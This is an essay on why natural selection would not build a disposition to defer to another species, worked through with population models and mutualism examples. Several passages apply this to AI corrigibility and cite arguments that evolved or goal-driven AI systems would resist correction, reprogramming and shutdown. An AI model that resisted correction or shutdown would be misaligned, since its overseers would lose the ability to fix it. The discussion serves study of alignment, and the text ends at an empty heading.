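# Why creatures selected for their own reproduction would not be expected to defer to another species

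## What the argument says and the terms it uses

Biologists explain most of the useful traits of living things by natural selection, in which variants that leave more copies of themselves become more common over the generations without anyone having to choose them. A creature shaped this way has no obvious reason to defer to another species, meaning to let that species' decisions override its own aims. The same reasoning applies to anything that copies itself with variations.

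Suppose a computer holds ten thousand small programs that do nothing but copy themselves into free memory. Copying errors make some copies differ from their originals, and when the memory fills up, the computer deletes programs at random to make room. A human operator can issue a stop command. Some programs check for the command before each round of copying and halt if they find it, while the rest never check. Suppose checking reduces the number of copies a program makes by one per cent. If the two kinds start out in equal numbers and the operator never issues the command, then after 500 rounds about seven programs that check will remain for every thousand that do not (0.99 to the power 500 is roughly 0.0066). If she did issue it, the programs that check would disappear sooner, because a halted program makes no copies.

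A few programs in this population might still let the operator switch them off, either because the decline is not quite complete or because a recent copying error restored the check. But somebody who knew only how the population came about would have no reason to expect this of a program picked at random.

### The argument in steps

Put generally, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Natural selection builds up heritable traits that raise their bearer's own reproduction relative to that of its rivals.
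2. Deferring to another species lowers the bearer's reproduction, or at best adds nothing to it.
3. Natural selection therefore builds up no disposition to defer to another species.
4. So there is no reason to expect such a disposition in a creature that natural selection has shaped.

A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including new ones and those where nobody is watching, so a single act of giving way is not a disposition.

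Step 2 is an empirical premise that may be false for a particular species in a particular environment. Even where it is true, two of the argument's inferences can fail.

The argument moves from "not rewarded" in step 2 to "not built" in step 3. But selection often works with crude mechanisms, so a tendency that does not help reproduction can come along with one that does. In the computer, the routine that looks for the stop command might also be the routine that finds free memory, and a program that lost it could not copy itself. Human kindness may be another example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, selection can produce altruistic feelings that do not discriminate between relatives, partners and outsiders, because the undiscriminating mechanism is sometimes the simplest and least resource-intensive one available. This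 is a gap in the argument, but it is unclear how wide, because being kind to strangers is much less than letting them decide whether one goes on living.

Step 4 concludes that a trait is absent because, by step 3, it was not built. This inference fails if the trait has another source. An engineer may have written the check into the first program, with too few rounds since then for it to disappear. A creature may learn to defer during its own lifetime. Or a breeder may use their own criterion to decide which individuals reproduce. This is selective breeding, which Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested is the better comparison for AI.

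The argument concludes only that there is no reason to expect deference, not that the creatures would resist. Programs that never look for the stop command are not fighting the operator. Predicting resistance requires a further premise, for instance that the operator regularly finds and deletes programs that ignore her, so that variants which hide from her leave more copies. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich do predict resistance in one kind of case. They think AI systems that competed in a truly Darwinian way would resist reprogramming and shutdown much as people resist manipulation and killing.

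### Natural selection and fitness

The three standard conditions for natural selection come from the geneticist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals in a population must differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation). The different types must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Parents must resemble their offspring in how much each contributes to later generations (heredity). While all three conditions hold, the population changes.

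The conditions are general enough for the argument to cover programs as well as animals. They do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so traits can pass through genes or cultural transmission. They also do not require scarcity. In Lewontin's example, two bacterial strains grow in more broth than they can use, and selection occurs if one strain divides faster. The argument therefore does not depend on a struggle between the creature and the species it might defer to, because a small difference in copying rate among the creature's own kind is enough.

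Godfrey-Smith (2007) corrects Lewontin's third condition in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. The trait must be heritable, but fitness itself need not be. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height makes no difference to reproduction from then on. Lewontin's later wording reflects this correction. Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes him calling the three conditions both necessary and sufficient, and step 3 relies on their being necessary. For natural selection to build up deference as such, creatures must differ in how far they defer, their offspring must take after them in this, and the more deferential ones must leave more offspring. According to step 2, the last condition is not met.

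Chemists have observed something close to the population of programs. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed an enzyme that copies RNA with the building blocks of RNA, then added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutants, and those that were copied faster than the original under the conditions in the tube took over the mixture. In one version, the researchers added a substance that interferes with copying, and the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double in number while a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. With the substance present and equal starting numbers, the mutant would outnumber the original by more than 1,400 to one after 41 minutes, as long as the building blocks lasted.

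Fitness measures this kind of advantage. Mark Ridley's textbook definition, which Godfrey-Smith reproduces, is the average number of offspring an individual leaves, relative to the number that an average member of the population leaves. The word "average" matters because if fitness meant the number of offspring an individual actually had, "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing, which is an old objection to Darwin's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* reports that philosophers of biology widely agree on the reply that fitness is a probabilistic disposition, comparable to fragility. An organism well equipped to have many offspring may by bad luck have none, just as a fragile glass may never break. Step 2 needs this reading too, because it makes "deference lowers fitness" a claim about what deferring tends to cause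 in a given environment, which evidence could show to be wrong.

The disposition is harder to quantify, and the expected number of offspring can mislead in at least two ways. One is that it ignores variability. An organism that leaves two offspring every year and one that alternates between one and three have the same average, but over two years the first lineage grows fourfold and the second only threefold.

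The other is timing. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types that both split into two, type A after one day and type B after two. Each individual leaves exactly two offspring, yet A takes over. The right measure here is the daily growth factor λ, which solves

1 = Σ λ^(−x) · l(x) · m(x),

where the sum runs over ages x in days, l(x) is the chance of living to age x and m(x) is the number of offspring at that age. For A this gives 1 = 2/λ, so λ = 2. For B it gives 1 = 2/λ², so λ is the square root of 2, about 1.41. After ten days one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32. Delay is one of the ways in which deference could be costly, since a creature that waits for permission loses time even if permission always comes.

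For this argument, a variant's fitness can usually mean the number of copies or offspring it is expected to leave relative to its rivals, with a correction when variants differ in how much that number varies or in when they reproduce.

### A selecting process and a creature's own goals

The term "reproductive optimiser" covers any system shaped by selection for its own reproduction, whether or not it wants to reproduce. Such selection is a process in a population, and it can happen without any individual wanting to reproduce. Spiegelman's RNA, for example, became very good at multiplying in a test tube, although none of the molecules wanted anything.

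Animals want things, but seldom reproduction itself. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, calls organisms "adaptation-executors, not fitness-maximizers". Hunger, sexual desire and concern for social standing led people's ancestors to leave more descendants, and people now act on these desires for their own sake. A couple who use contraception, for example, satisfy a desire that evolved because it led to reproduction, while preventing reproduction. Alexander adds that millions of people choose not to have children because children would interfere with a career or a way of life.

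Some writers think critics of evolution's record make too much of such cases. The online essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* notes that devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old and that humans, if present trends continue, are on course to be the most successful species ever by evolution's measure. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that human desires no longer have anything to do with reproduction. But a population can grow fast while its members pursue sex, food and company without thinking about their genetic legacy, so there is still a distinction between what evolution selects for and what creatures want.

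A wolf ignores human orders because it acts on appetites and fears that helped earlier wolves reproduce, and carrying out another species' decisions did not help them do so. It is not trying to spread its genes, and it does not estimate its own fitness. This limits the argument, because a species that controls the wolf's food or company may get it to obey a good deal, even when obeying leaves it with fewer offspring.

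Another argument for expecting resistance to correction is based on goals rather than ancestry. If Anyone Builds It's *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, part of the online supplement to a book on AI risk, argues that most goals are easier to achieve if nobody can change them, so a capable reasoner with almost any goal has reason to resist being altered or shut down. It gives the example of a pill that would make a person enjoy murder. Someone who objects to murder now will refuse the pill, however pleasant life might be after taking it. Boudry and Friederich rightly treat this argument as separate from the one about selection, since it could apply to a single machine that was built by hand and never copied, and selection also shapes things that have no goals, such as RNA molecules.

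### Deference and corrigibility

A creature defers to another party when it lets that party's decisions override its own aims, including decisions to correct or stop it. Deference is easy to confuse with similar behaviour, and a useful way to tell them apart is to see what the creature does when the other party tells it to stop.

Cooperation benefits both partners. Biologists call it mutualism when the partners belong to different species and the benefit is in fitness. Each partner keeps its own aims, so if one tells the other to stop doing something, the other has a reason to comply only as long as the arrangement is worth more to it than continuing.

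The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* defines altruism as behaviour that increases other organisms' expected number of offspring and reduces the altruist's own, whether or not it intends to help. The reference entry *Altruism, Biological* counts only help to members of the same species, which would exclude the behaviour between species discussed here. Under both definitions, altruism differs from deference, and either can occur without the other. An animal that obeys an order to leave poisoned food alone is deferring, but it is not altruistic because it benefits from obeying. A helper that keeps helping after being told to stop may be altruistic, but it is not deferring.

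Tameness is an absence of alarm and aggression around humans, which is different from deference. A tame horse lets a stranger stroke its neck but may still refuse to walk into a trailer. Fear produces compliance, often immediate and complete, but the compliance depends on the threat and tends to lapse when the threat is out of sight. Deference would have to persist even then, so it is hard to verify from behaviour under supervision. A creature that follows another's lead only when doing so suits it can also look deferential. Deference is a matter of degree, since a creature may yield on some decisions and not on others. The decisions that matter most for the argument are those that go against what the creature would otherwise do.

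In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, the counterpart of deference is corrigibility, which means accepting correction, modification and shutdown by one's overseers. If Anyone Builds It defines the word as "able to be corrected" and dates its own proposal that researchers aim for this property to 2014. The proposal asked for systems that reliably want to help their programmers and do not hinder them, even as the systems grow more capable and while their other goals are still imperfect. Corrigibility is more specific than deference in general because it concerns a particular set of overseers and includes letting them change what the system wants.

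Alignment researchers took up the question because developers expect to get an AI system's goals wrong at first and correct them through further training. Astral Codex Ten stresses that this works only if the system does not hide its faults or resist the correction. Researchers therefore want to know whether a capable system would accept correction without anyone having designed it to, and evolved creatures are an obvious source of evidence. Some also apply the argument directly to AI. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects competition to favour systems with no motivation to cooperate with people.

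## Why natural selection does not favour serving another species

### Darwin's test

In chapter 6 of *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin wrote that if anyone could prove that even one part of a species had formed "for the exclusive good of another species", it would "annihilate my theory". But he accepted that natural selection often produces structures that injure other species, such as the adder's fang, or the ovipositor with which an ichneumon wasp lays its eggs inside living insects.

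The word "exclusive" matters because Darwin accepted that species constantly profit from one another's bodies and instincts. His test concerns why a trait arose, and who benefits from it now may be a poor guide to that. For example, the seams between a young mammal's skull bones make birth easier, but Darwin inferred that they did not arise for that purpose. Young birds and reptiles have the same seams, and they only have to climb out of a broken egg.

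Darwin then considered the rattlesnake, which some naturalists supposed has a rattle in order to warn its prey. This would help the prey and harm the snake. Darwin replied that he would almost as soon believe that a cat curls the end of its tail before springing in order to warn the mouse. He offered no other explanation of the rattle in 1859. Darwin Online, a website that compares the six editions, shows that he added one in 1872, when he suggested that the rattle frightens off the many birds and beasts that attack venomous snakes.

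Aphids were a harder case for Darwin because they seem to give ants a sweet fluid voluntarily. To test this, he removed all the ants from about a dozen aphids on a dock plant and kept the ants away for several hours. None of the aphids excreted, even when he stroked them with a hair to imitate an ant's antennae. He then let one ant back, and each aphid lifted its abdomen and excreted a drop as soon as it felt the ant's antennae. Very young aphids did the same, which showed that the behaviour was instinctive.

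Darwin explained that the fluid is extremely sticky, so the aphid benefits when an ant takes it away. According to Darwin Online, he wrote in the early editions that this was "probably" a convenience to the aphids, and changed this to "no doubt" in 1869. It is still a conjecture, and a defender of the theory could invent a similar one for almost any apparent service to another species. Such cases are a demanding test of the theory only if somebody checks the conjectures, for instance by counting the offspring that aphids leave with and without ants.

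### The frequency of a deferential variant

Darwin gave his reason in words, but a short calculation leads to the same place. Suppose a population contains two types. The ordinary type has a fitness of 1. Deferring to another species costs the deferential type a fraction c of its offspring, so its fitness is 1 − c. The other species gains a benefit b. If the deferential type makes up a share p of this generation, its share of the next is

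p′ = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)].

The numerator is the number of offspring of the deferential type, and the denominator is the number of offspring in the whole population. The benefit b does not appear because it consists of extra offspring in another species, which are not part of this population. The result would be the same even if b were a thousand times larger than c.

The ratio of deferential to ordinary individuals, p/(1 − p), is multiplied by 1 − c each generation. The average reproductive loss, c, would be 0.02 if one deferential creature in fifty received an order that left it with no offspring. If the two types started in equal numbers, the ratio after 100 generations would be 0.98 to the power 100, or about 0.13, so deferential individuals would make up about 12 per cent of the population. After 200 generations they would make up less than 2 per cent.

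Here c is what the creature loses by deferring minus anything it gains. Darwin originally wrote that selection never produces anything injurious to its bearer. According to Darwin Online, he changed this in 1872 to any structure "more injurious than beneficial", which similarly weighs harm against benefit.

If the benefit to the other species, b, also improves the surroundings for deferential creatures and their rivals equally, the deferential share of the population falls more slowly but still falls. Suppose the improvement adds 0.5 to the fitness of both types. The odds are then multiplied by 1.48/1.5, or about 0.987, each generation, and the deferential share after 200 generations is about 6 per cent instead of 2. The share falls even if the whole population is growing quickly. To reverse the decline, the benefit would have to reach deferential creatures or their relatives more than it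 reaches their rivals.

### The Price equation and Hamilton's rule

The two-type model is simple enough to invite the suspicion that the result depends on its simplicity. The Price equation, which the American George Price derived while working in London, removes most of that worry because it holds for any trait and any pattern of reproduction:

w̄ Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

Here z is the amount of the trait in an individual, z̄ is its average in the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that average over one generation. An individual has w offspring, and the population average is w̄. The covariance, cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring and negative if they tend to have fewer. In the last term, Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and the average of its offspring, and E means the average over all parents. This term covers copying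 errors and other biases in inheritance, and it is zero if offspring have, on average, the same amount of the trait as their parents.

To recover the earlier result, set z to 1 for deferential individuals and 0 for the rest, so that z̄ is simply p. Fitness is then w = 1 − cz, the covariance is −cp(1 − p), and

Δp = −cp(1 − p) / (1 − cp).

With c = 0.02 and p = 0.5, the share of deferential individuals falls by about half a percentage point in the first generation, as before. The equation also covers populations in which individuals defer to different degrees and deference reduces some individuals' reproduction far more than others'. Average deference still falls as long as more deferential individuals tend to leave fewer offspring and offspring are not, on average, more deferential than their parents.

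A trait that leaves its bearer with fewer offspring can still spread if it helps the right recipients. Darwin noticed this in the honeybee, whose barbed sting often stays in the victim, killing the bee. He argued that natural selection can favour stinging if it is useful to the community on the whole, even though some members die. The biologist W. D. Hamilton formalised the idea in the 1960s, and the doctoral thesis *Coevolutionary Adaptation in Mutualisms* (Wyatt, 2014) shows how Hamilton's rule follows from the Price equation.

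Suppose each individual has one partner that may help it. Let x be 1 if the individual carries a variant for helping and 0 if it does not, and let y be the same for its partner. Helping costs the helper c and gives the recipient b, so fitness is

w = k − cx + by,

where k is the fitness of an individual that neither gives nor receives help. Putting this into the covariance gives −c var(x) + b cov(x, y), where var(x) measures how much individuals differ in x. Dividing by var(x) leaves −c + rb, with r = cov(x, y)/var(x). The variant therefore spreads if

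rb > c,

which is Hamilton's rule. In this setting r, the relatedness, has a plain meaning. It is the chance that a carrier's partner is also a carrier, minus the chance that a non-carrier's partner is one. Between full siblings it is about one half, so help that costs 0.02 spreads if the sibling gains more than 0.04.

If the recipient belongs to another species, r = 0. A human, for example, does not carry the wolf's variant for deferring to humans, whether or not the wolf beside them carries it. The rule then becomes 0 > c, which is false for any positive c, however large b is.

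The many genes that wolves and humans share do not raise r, because r depends on genetic differences between wolves that defer and wolves that do not, rather than on overall similarity between the species. Humans share those genes equally with both kinds of wolf, so helping humans does not make the deferential variant more common among wolves.

There is a narrow exception when both species contain helpers and helpers of one species tend to live beside helpers of the other, which makes relatedness (r) between the species positive. *Genetics of mutualism* (Frank, 1994) found that such spatial correlations make help that reduces the helper's own reproduction more likely to spread. *Can natural selection favour altruism between species?* (Wyatt, West and Gardner, 2013) then examined whether the correlations could arise on their own.

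In one model, two species lived along a row of patches, with one individual of each species in every patch. Helpers had fewer offspring so that their patch-mate could have more, and they did not choose whom to help. Offspring mostly stayed where they were born. When an individual died without offspring to replace it, the two nearest members of its species competed for the place. Most helpers died out, but where helpers of both species happened to share a patch, they could out-reproduce their neighbours and spread along the row together.

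Helping won only when its benefit, b, was very large. In a population where copying errors kept turning helpers into non-helpers and back, b had to exceed about 6.4 to 7.1, depending on the cost of helping, when an individual without any help had a fecundity of 1.

Wyatt and colleagues found that they could describe the outcome either as altruism towards the other species or as altruism towards the helper's own kin, who later live among more helpful neighbours. Because the second description is always available, they concluded that Darwin was right that benefits to another species are never the only explanation of an evolved trait. I think this vindicates Darwin only modestly, because their analysis did not settle which description is better.

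Quickfall and Marshall (2017), in *The evolution of mutualism with modifiers*, narrow the exception further by adding a second gene that can switch helping off. If helpers in the two species match only at the gene for helping, the switch-off gene spreads, because its carriers still receive help without the burden of giving it. Helping lasts only if the match extends across the whole genome. They suggest that this may hold for symbionts that pass from parent to offspring inside their hosts, a much closer tie than a wolf has to a human. They also prefer to treat the partner species as a vehicle that carries help back to the giver's own relatives. Hare, Blossey and Reeve (2018), in *Value of species and the evolution of conservation ethics*, explain human care for other species by a rule of the same form as Hamilton's, in which the benefits also return to the giver.

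### Costly and costless deference

The calculations so far support the strong claim that natural selection removes deference that reduces a creature's number of offspring. A weaker claim is that natural selection does not build up deference that leaves this number unchanged. The weaker claim matters because deference may have almost no effect on reproduction for a creature that seldom meets the other species or seldom disagrees with it.

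If deference does not affect reproduction (c = 0), the share of the deferential type changes only by genetic drift, which is luck in who leaves offspring. The chance that a neutral variant like this eventually takes over equals its present share. A single new copy has a 10 per cent chance in a population of ten and a 0.1 per cent chance in a population of a thousand. Deference can therefore become universal, but it is no more likely to do so than any other equally common neutral variant, including one for ignoring the other species.

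Drift also weakens the strong claim in very small populations. By the standard approximation, a single copy of a gene that reduces its carrier's reproduction by 2 per cent has about an 8 per cent chance of taking over a population of ten, but effectively no chance in a population of a thousand.

Rare accidents might have larger effects than these figures indicate. *Altruists Proliferate Even at a Selective Disadvantage within Their Own Niche* argues that altruism will sometimes become common by chance even under strong selection against it, and that populations are especially likely to found new niches at those times. They do so because altruists keep alive individuals who would otherwise die, which lets the population explore new ways of living. But deferring to another species would not obviously have that effect.

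A trait can also outlast its usefulness. Darwin's example is the upland goose, which has webbed feet because its ancestors swam. Similarly, a population that once benefited from deferring to another species might keep deferring for a while, though copying errors would gradually eliminate the trait. If one copy in a thousand loses the trait each generation, and selection does not remove those without it, about half the population will have lost it after 700 generations.

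A real disposition to defer would need several parts, rather than the single variant, present or absent, assumed so far. The creature would have to recognise the other party's decisions, give them priority over hunger or fear, and do so reliably. Darwin held that natural selection can build complex things only through slight successive variations, each good for its possessor. Biologists call this cumulative selection, and it is far faster than drift.

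Suppose one part of a disposition requires a particular copying error that occurs once in a million copies. In a population of a million, that error turns up about once a generation. If it gives a 2 per cent reproductive advantage, each new copy has about a 4 per cent chance of spreading through the whole population, so a successful one should appear within about 25 generations and then take roughly 1,400 more to spread. If the error makes no difference to reproduction, each copy's chance is one in a million, and the expected wait for a successful one is about a million generations. A disposition with ten parts that make no difference to reproduction would need this to happen ten times, while further errors damaged the parts already in place.

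However, the parts might have evolved for other reasons. In stalked barnacles, small folds of skin hold the eggs in place and also help slightly with breathing. Darwin believed that selection had enlarged folds like these into the gills of a related family. An animal that already gives way to stronger members of its own group may have much of what it needs to give way to another species, which would make deference easier to evolve than the ten-part calculation implies. But natural selection would redirect the habit towards another species only as far as each step left the animal with more offspring, unless a breeder was choosing the parents.

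### The good of the species

People sometimes expect creatures to serve others because they think nature works for the good of the species or the whole ecosystem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many ecologists of the mid-twentieth century, and some students of animal behaviour such as Konrad Lorenz, also routinely assumed that natural selection would benefit the group or species. R. A. Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright, who founded modern evolutionary theory, had known that selection between groups could in principle favour altruism, but doubted that it mattered much.

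Natural selection does not favour a trait merely because it is good for the species. In a population of predators that hunt sparingly to avoid exhausting their prey, a variant that hunts more leaves more offspring, while all the predators share the loss of prey. The variant therefore spreads, even if the population ends up hungry. The good of the species does not affect which type spreads because both types share it, as with the shared benefit discussed earlier.

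George C. Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) turned many biologists against such explanations. In its chapter *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, Williams denied that a species is an adapted unit or that any mechanisms function for its survival. Each individual is adapted to an environment that includes the other members of its population. An ecosystem is even less likely to be an adapted unit, because ecosystems do not generally leave offspring that resemble them and so do not meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

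Hendrycks uses the same reasoning to answer people who would welcome AI systems as humanity's successors. He argues that evolution among AIs could trap them in arms races that are bad for the AIs as well. He also claims that selfish species typically have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards others. This claim compares different species, whereas the derivation compares variants within one species and does not require the selfish species to win.

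Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, which sides with Williams's critics, presents his argument as an empirical claim that adaptations for the good of a group can evolve in principle, but that selection within groups almost always overpowers selection between them. Supporters of multilevel selection, the view that selection acts on groups as well as individuals, think selection between groups prevails more often than he allowed.

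Deference can spread if another species protects the groups that show more of it. Suppose one group of 100 has 80 deferential members and another has 20, and deferring reduces an individual's offspring by 2 per cent. The other species protects the more deferential group, so everyone in it leaves 50 per cent more offspring. After one generation, the deferential share falls slightly within each group, to 79.7 and 19.7 per cent, but rises from 50 to 55.5 per cent overall because the protected group has grown much more. This rise cannot last if the groups stay separate, since deference keeps declining inside each of them. Something has to keep renewing the differences between groups, for instance by mixing the members and forming new groups in which deferential individuals again end up together.

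The example works only because the obedient group receives protection in return. Without that protection, the group with 80 deferential members has an average fitness of 0.984 and the group with 20 has 0.996, so selection between groups also works against deference. Multilevel selection can explain sacrifice for one's own group, but not service whose benefits all go to another species.

Biologists still disagree about how much effect selection between groups has had. Fifty years after Williams's book appeared, a reassessment by Boomsma argued that group selection can shift gene frequencies under very restricted conditions but never produces lasting group adaptations that individual selection does not explain better. The Evolution and Medicine Review endorses that reassessment. Quickfall and Marshall note that the multilevel and kin-based methods make identical predictions about the direction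 of selection. If so, much of the dispute is about which description explains more, and the argument about deference does not depend on how it is resolved.

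## How evolved creatures nevertheless come to serve other species

Soil bacteria feed soybeans, small fish pick parasites off larger ones, and a wild African bird leads people to honey. All of them evolved by natural selection, yet they serve another species. A creature may do this because it benefits too, because the other species deceives or overpowers it, or because it treats the other species in a way it evolved to treat its own kind. Serving another species does not imply that a creature would also stop when told to.

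### Service that pays

The two-type model put a creature's losses and gains together in a single number, c. To see when service pays, it helps to separate them. Let c now be the fraction of its offspring that the giver loses by helping, b the benefit to the other species, and k the share of b that comes back, counted in the giver's own offspring. The giver's fitness is 1 − c + kb, while a rival that does not help has a fitness of 1. Helping therefore spreads if

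kb > c.

With c = 0.02 and b = 0.10, helping spreads only if k exceeds 20 per cent. If 30 per cent of the benefit returns to the helpers, they gain one per cent on their rivals each generation, and starting from equal numbers they make up about 88 per cent of the population after 200 generations. If only 10 per cent returns, they lose one per cent on their rivals each generation and fall to about 12 per cent of the population over the same period.

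The difficulty lies in k, because the return has to reach helpers more than it reaches their rivals. Legumes such as soybeans and peas are an example. They house bacteria called rhizobia in small root swellings called nodules. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, which is called fixing it, and the plant supplies them with carbon compounds. Fixing nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could use for their own growth. According to *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, several strains usually infect the same plant, and each new plant acquires its rhizobia from the soil instead of inheriting them from its parent. If a plant feeds all its nodules equally, a strain that fixes no nitrogen gets the same return as its neighbours and keeps the energy it would have used. A strain that fixes nitrogen then has a k of zero relative to its rivals, however well the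 plant does.

Fixing nitrogen might still benefit the bacteria if the plant leaked useful substances to their relatives in the nearby soil, or if it grew larger and had more to share. West, Kiers and colleagues (2002) modelled both possibilities in *Sanctions and mutualism stability* and found that neither was enough to favour fixing.

*Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating* defines two mechanisms that can direct benefits back to helpers. In partner choice, an individual rewards cooperative partners over uncooperative ones. In partner fidelity feedback, partners interact so often that each helps itself by helping the other. Legumes may also use sanctions, reducing supplies to nodules that perform badly. *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* distinguishes these sanctions, which a plant imposes after accepting the bacteria, from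 its initial choice of a strain.

### Soybeans and their bacteria

In 2003, Toby Kiers, Ford Denison and two colleagues tested whether soybeans impose sanctions. They used a single strain of bacteria and changed the air around it, because if they had compared a strain that fixes nitrogen with one that does not, the plant might have reacted to some other difference between the strains. UC Davis' *Cooperation is a No-brainer for Symbiotic Bacteria* explains that they surrounded the nodules with a mixture of argon and oxygen, which cut fixation to about 1 per cent of normal. They did this to whole plants, to one half of a divided root system, and to individual nodules.

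At all three scales, the bacteria in ordinary air grew to larger numbers inside the nodules. Stopping fixation roughly halved the bacteria's reproductive success. Within 48 hours, the nodules that supplied no nitrogen also contained less oxygen and let less in, so the researchers think the plant punishes the bacteria by restricting their oxygen. The bacteria might instead have run short of nitrogen themselves, but the researchers estimated that even 1 per cent of normal fixation would have given them enough to quadruple during the ten-day single-nodule experiment.

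A penalty of this size would outweigh a small reproductive gain from not helping. If a strain left 2 per cent more descendants by not fixing nitrogen but then lost half of them in each round of infection, its ratio to the fixing strain would fall to about a thousandth of the starting value after ten rounds. The penalty also seems to increase as fixation falls. Kiers (2006) set fixation at about 1, 17, 33, 50 and 100 per cent of the bacteria's potential and found that their fitness rose with the amount they fixed.

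Sanctions probably work less well outside the laboratory. *Determinants of Host Range Specificity* says it is less clear whether legumes actively penalise poor nodules in natural soil, where a single nodule is likely to contain a mixed population of rhizobia. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* reports that mixed nodules were common in annual lupines in the field. Rhizobia that fix little nitrogen may escape the full penalty by sharing a nodule with better fixers.

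Even where sanctions work, they don't dispose the bacteria to obey the plant. The plant reacts to nitrogen, so bacteria that supply it leave more descendants, but a strain that could trigger the same reaction using less energy would leave even more.

Some of the bacteria in pea nodules seem to serve the plant more completely. They swell into specialised cells called bacteroids, which fix nitrogen and, according to *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, can never return to living freely in the soil. A bacteroid gives up all its own reproduction, so c is 1, and no return to the bacteroid itself could make up for that. But a nodule usually holds the descendants of a single bacterium, and those that did not specialise presumably escape into the soil when the nodule breaks down. The bacteroid's sacrifice can therefore benefit near-identical copies of itself, as Hamilton's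 rule requires. Likewise, selection could favour a creature's obedience to an order never to reproduce only if the reward went to its relatives.

### Cleaner fish and honeyguides

Fish can adjust their behaviour to a partner's reactions more than bacteria can. The cleaner wrasse *Labroides dimidiatus* eats parasites from the skin, gills and sometimes mouths of larger reef fish, known as its clients, but it prefers their mucus. Biologists count eating the mucus as cheating. Cleaners and clients meet often, and *Arginine Vasotocin Regulation of Interspecific Cooperative Behaviour in a Cleaner Fish* gives an average of 144 visits a day for one species of rabbitfish.

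According to *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making*, clients that lose mucus to a cleaner typically swim off if they have access to several cleaning stations, and typically chase the cleaner if they have access to only one. Cleaners can learn from such reactions by watching other cleaners. Truskanov, Emery and Bshary (2020), in *Juvenile cleaner fish can socially learn the consequences of cheating*, let juveniles watch adults interact with model clients. Juveniles that had seen clients flee from cheating adults later cooperated more. But juveniles also learned which clients they could exploit, and came to prefer those that put up with cheating.

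Male and female cleaners often work in pairs, and a male may also punish a female whose cheating drives a client away. *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see* tested the prediction that females cheat more when the male cannot see them. The researchers put the male behind a transparent or an opaque partition and offered the female a plate with 12 pieces of flake food and two pieces of prawn, which cleaners prefer. They left the plate in the water while she ate flakes but removed it as soon as she took prawn. They then released the male for about 30 seconds and recorded whether he punished her. They concluded that the fish take account of what a partner can see. Because a cleaner's restraint depends partly on who is watching, it falls short of deference, which would have to persist when nobody was.

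The honeyguide looks more obedient, because it comes when people call. Greater honeyguides eat beeswax, and people are much better than the birds at opening bees' nests. *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* describes how a honey-hunter attracts the bird with loud sounds, and the bird answers with a chattering call and flies towards a nest. The hunter then subdues the bees and takes the honey, and the bird eats the wax left behind.

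In the Mozambican bush, Claire Spottiswoode and her colleagues played the call used by local Yao honey-hunters and compared it with other sounds of similar loudness. According to VOA, the American broadcaster, the other sounds were a person saying words connected with honey-hunting and the calls of local doves. *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism* reports that the Yao call raised the chance of being guided by a honeyguide from about 33 to 66 per cent, and the overall chance of finding a nest this way from 17 to 54 per cent.

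These figures show that the birds respond to a human signal, but a bird that came only for the wax would respond too. The birds often start the hunt themselves. *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini* reports interviews with 77 honey-hunters who used honeyguides, 20 of whom saw no need to call because the bird would make the first contact. Yao hunters leave wax for the bird after a harvest but give it nothing when they decide not to open a nest.

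Honeyguides sometimes lead people to animals other than bees, including snakes. Some honey-hunters' accounts suggest that the bird does this to punish people who failed to reward it. *To Bees or Not to Bees* compares this explanation with four others, including a warning of danger and a memory error, and judges punishment unlikely. On that evidence, the bird's only known way to penalise a hunter who doesn't reward it is to stop guiding.

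### Partners that stay together

Penalties require a partner that can react. If neither species can react, helping may still spread if helpful members of one species tend to live beside helpful members of the other. In Frank's 1994 model, natural selection and ecological processes can create this pattern even if the two species start out mixed at random.

Cooperation between species can be hard to start. *The Origin of Synergistic Symbiosis* (Frank, 1995) simulated 1,000 primitive cells containing two species of genetic strand. Each strand carried a trait that slowed its own copying and sped up the other species' copying, and cells whose contents grew more were more likely to reproduce. Selection removed the trait if it began below a certain level. Above that level, each species' help increased the return it got from the other, and both became more helpful. With a threshold of 0.1, each species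 already had to be slowing its own copying by 10 per cent before it met its partner, which Frank considers very unlikely. Cooperation started easily only when the trait helped the other species' copying much more than it slowed the strand's own. Once started, cooperation increased until neither species could grow without the other.

Mitochondria, the structures that supply most animal and plant cells with usable energy, descend from bacteria that took a similar path. They now pass from parent to offspring inside the host's own cells, so what helps the host reproduce generally helps them too. They serve their host about as completely as one organism can serve another, but this seldom requires deference because their interests seldom conflict. When their interests do conflict, the mitochondria do not defer. In many flowering plants, mitochondria reach the next generation through seeds but not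 through pollen, and some mitochondrial variants that make a plant's pollen sterile have spread. Selection has then favoured genes in the plant's own chromosomes that restore fertile pollen.

### How the arrangement ends

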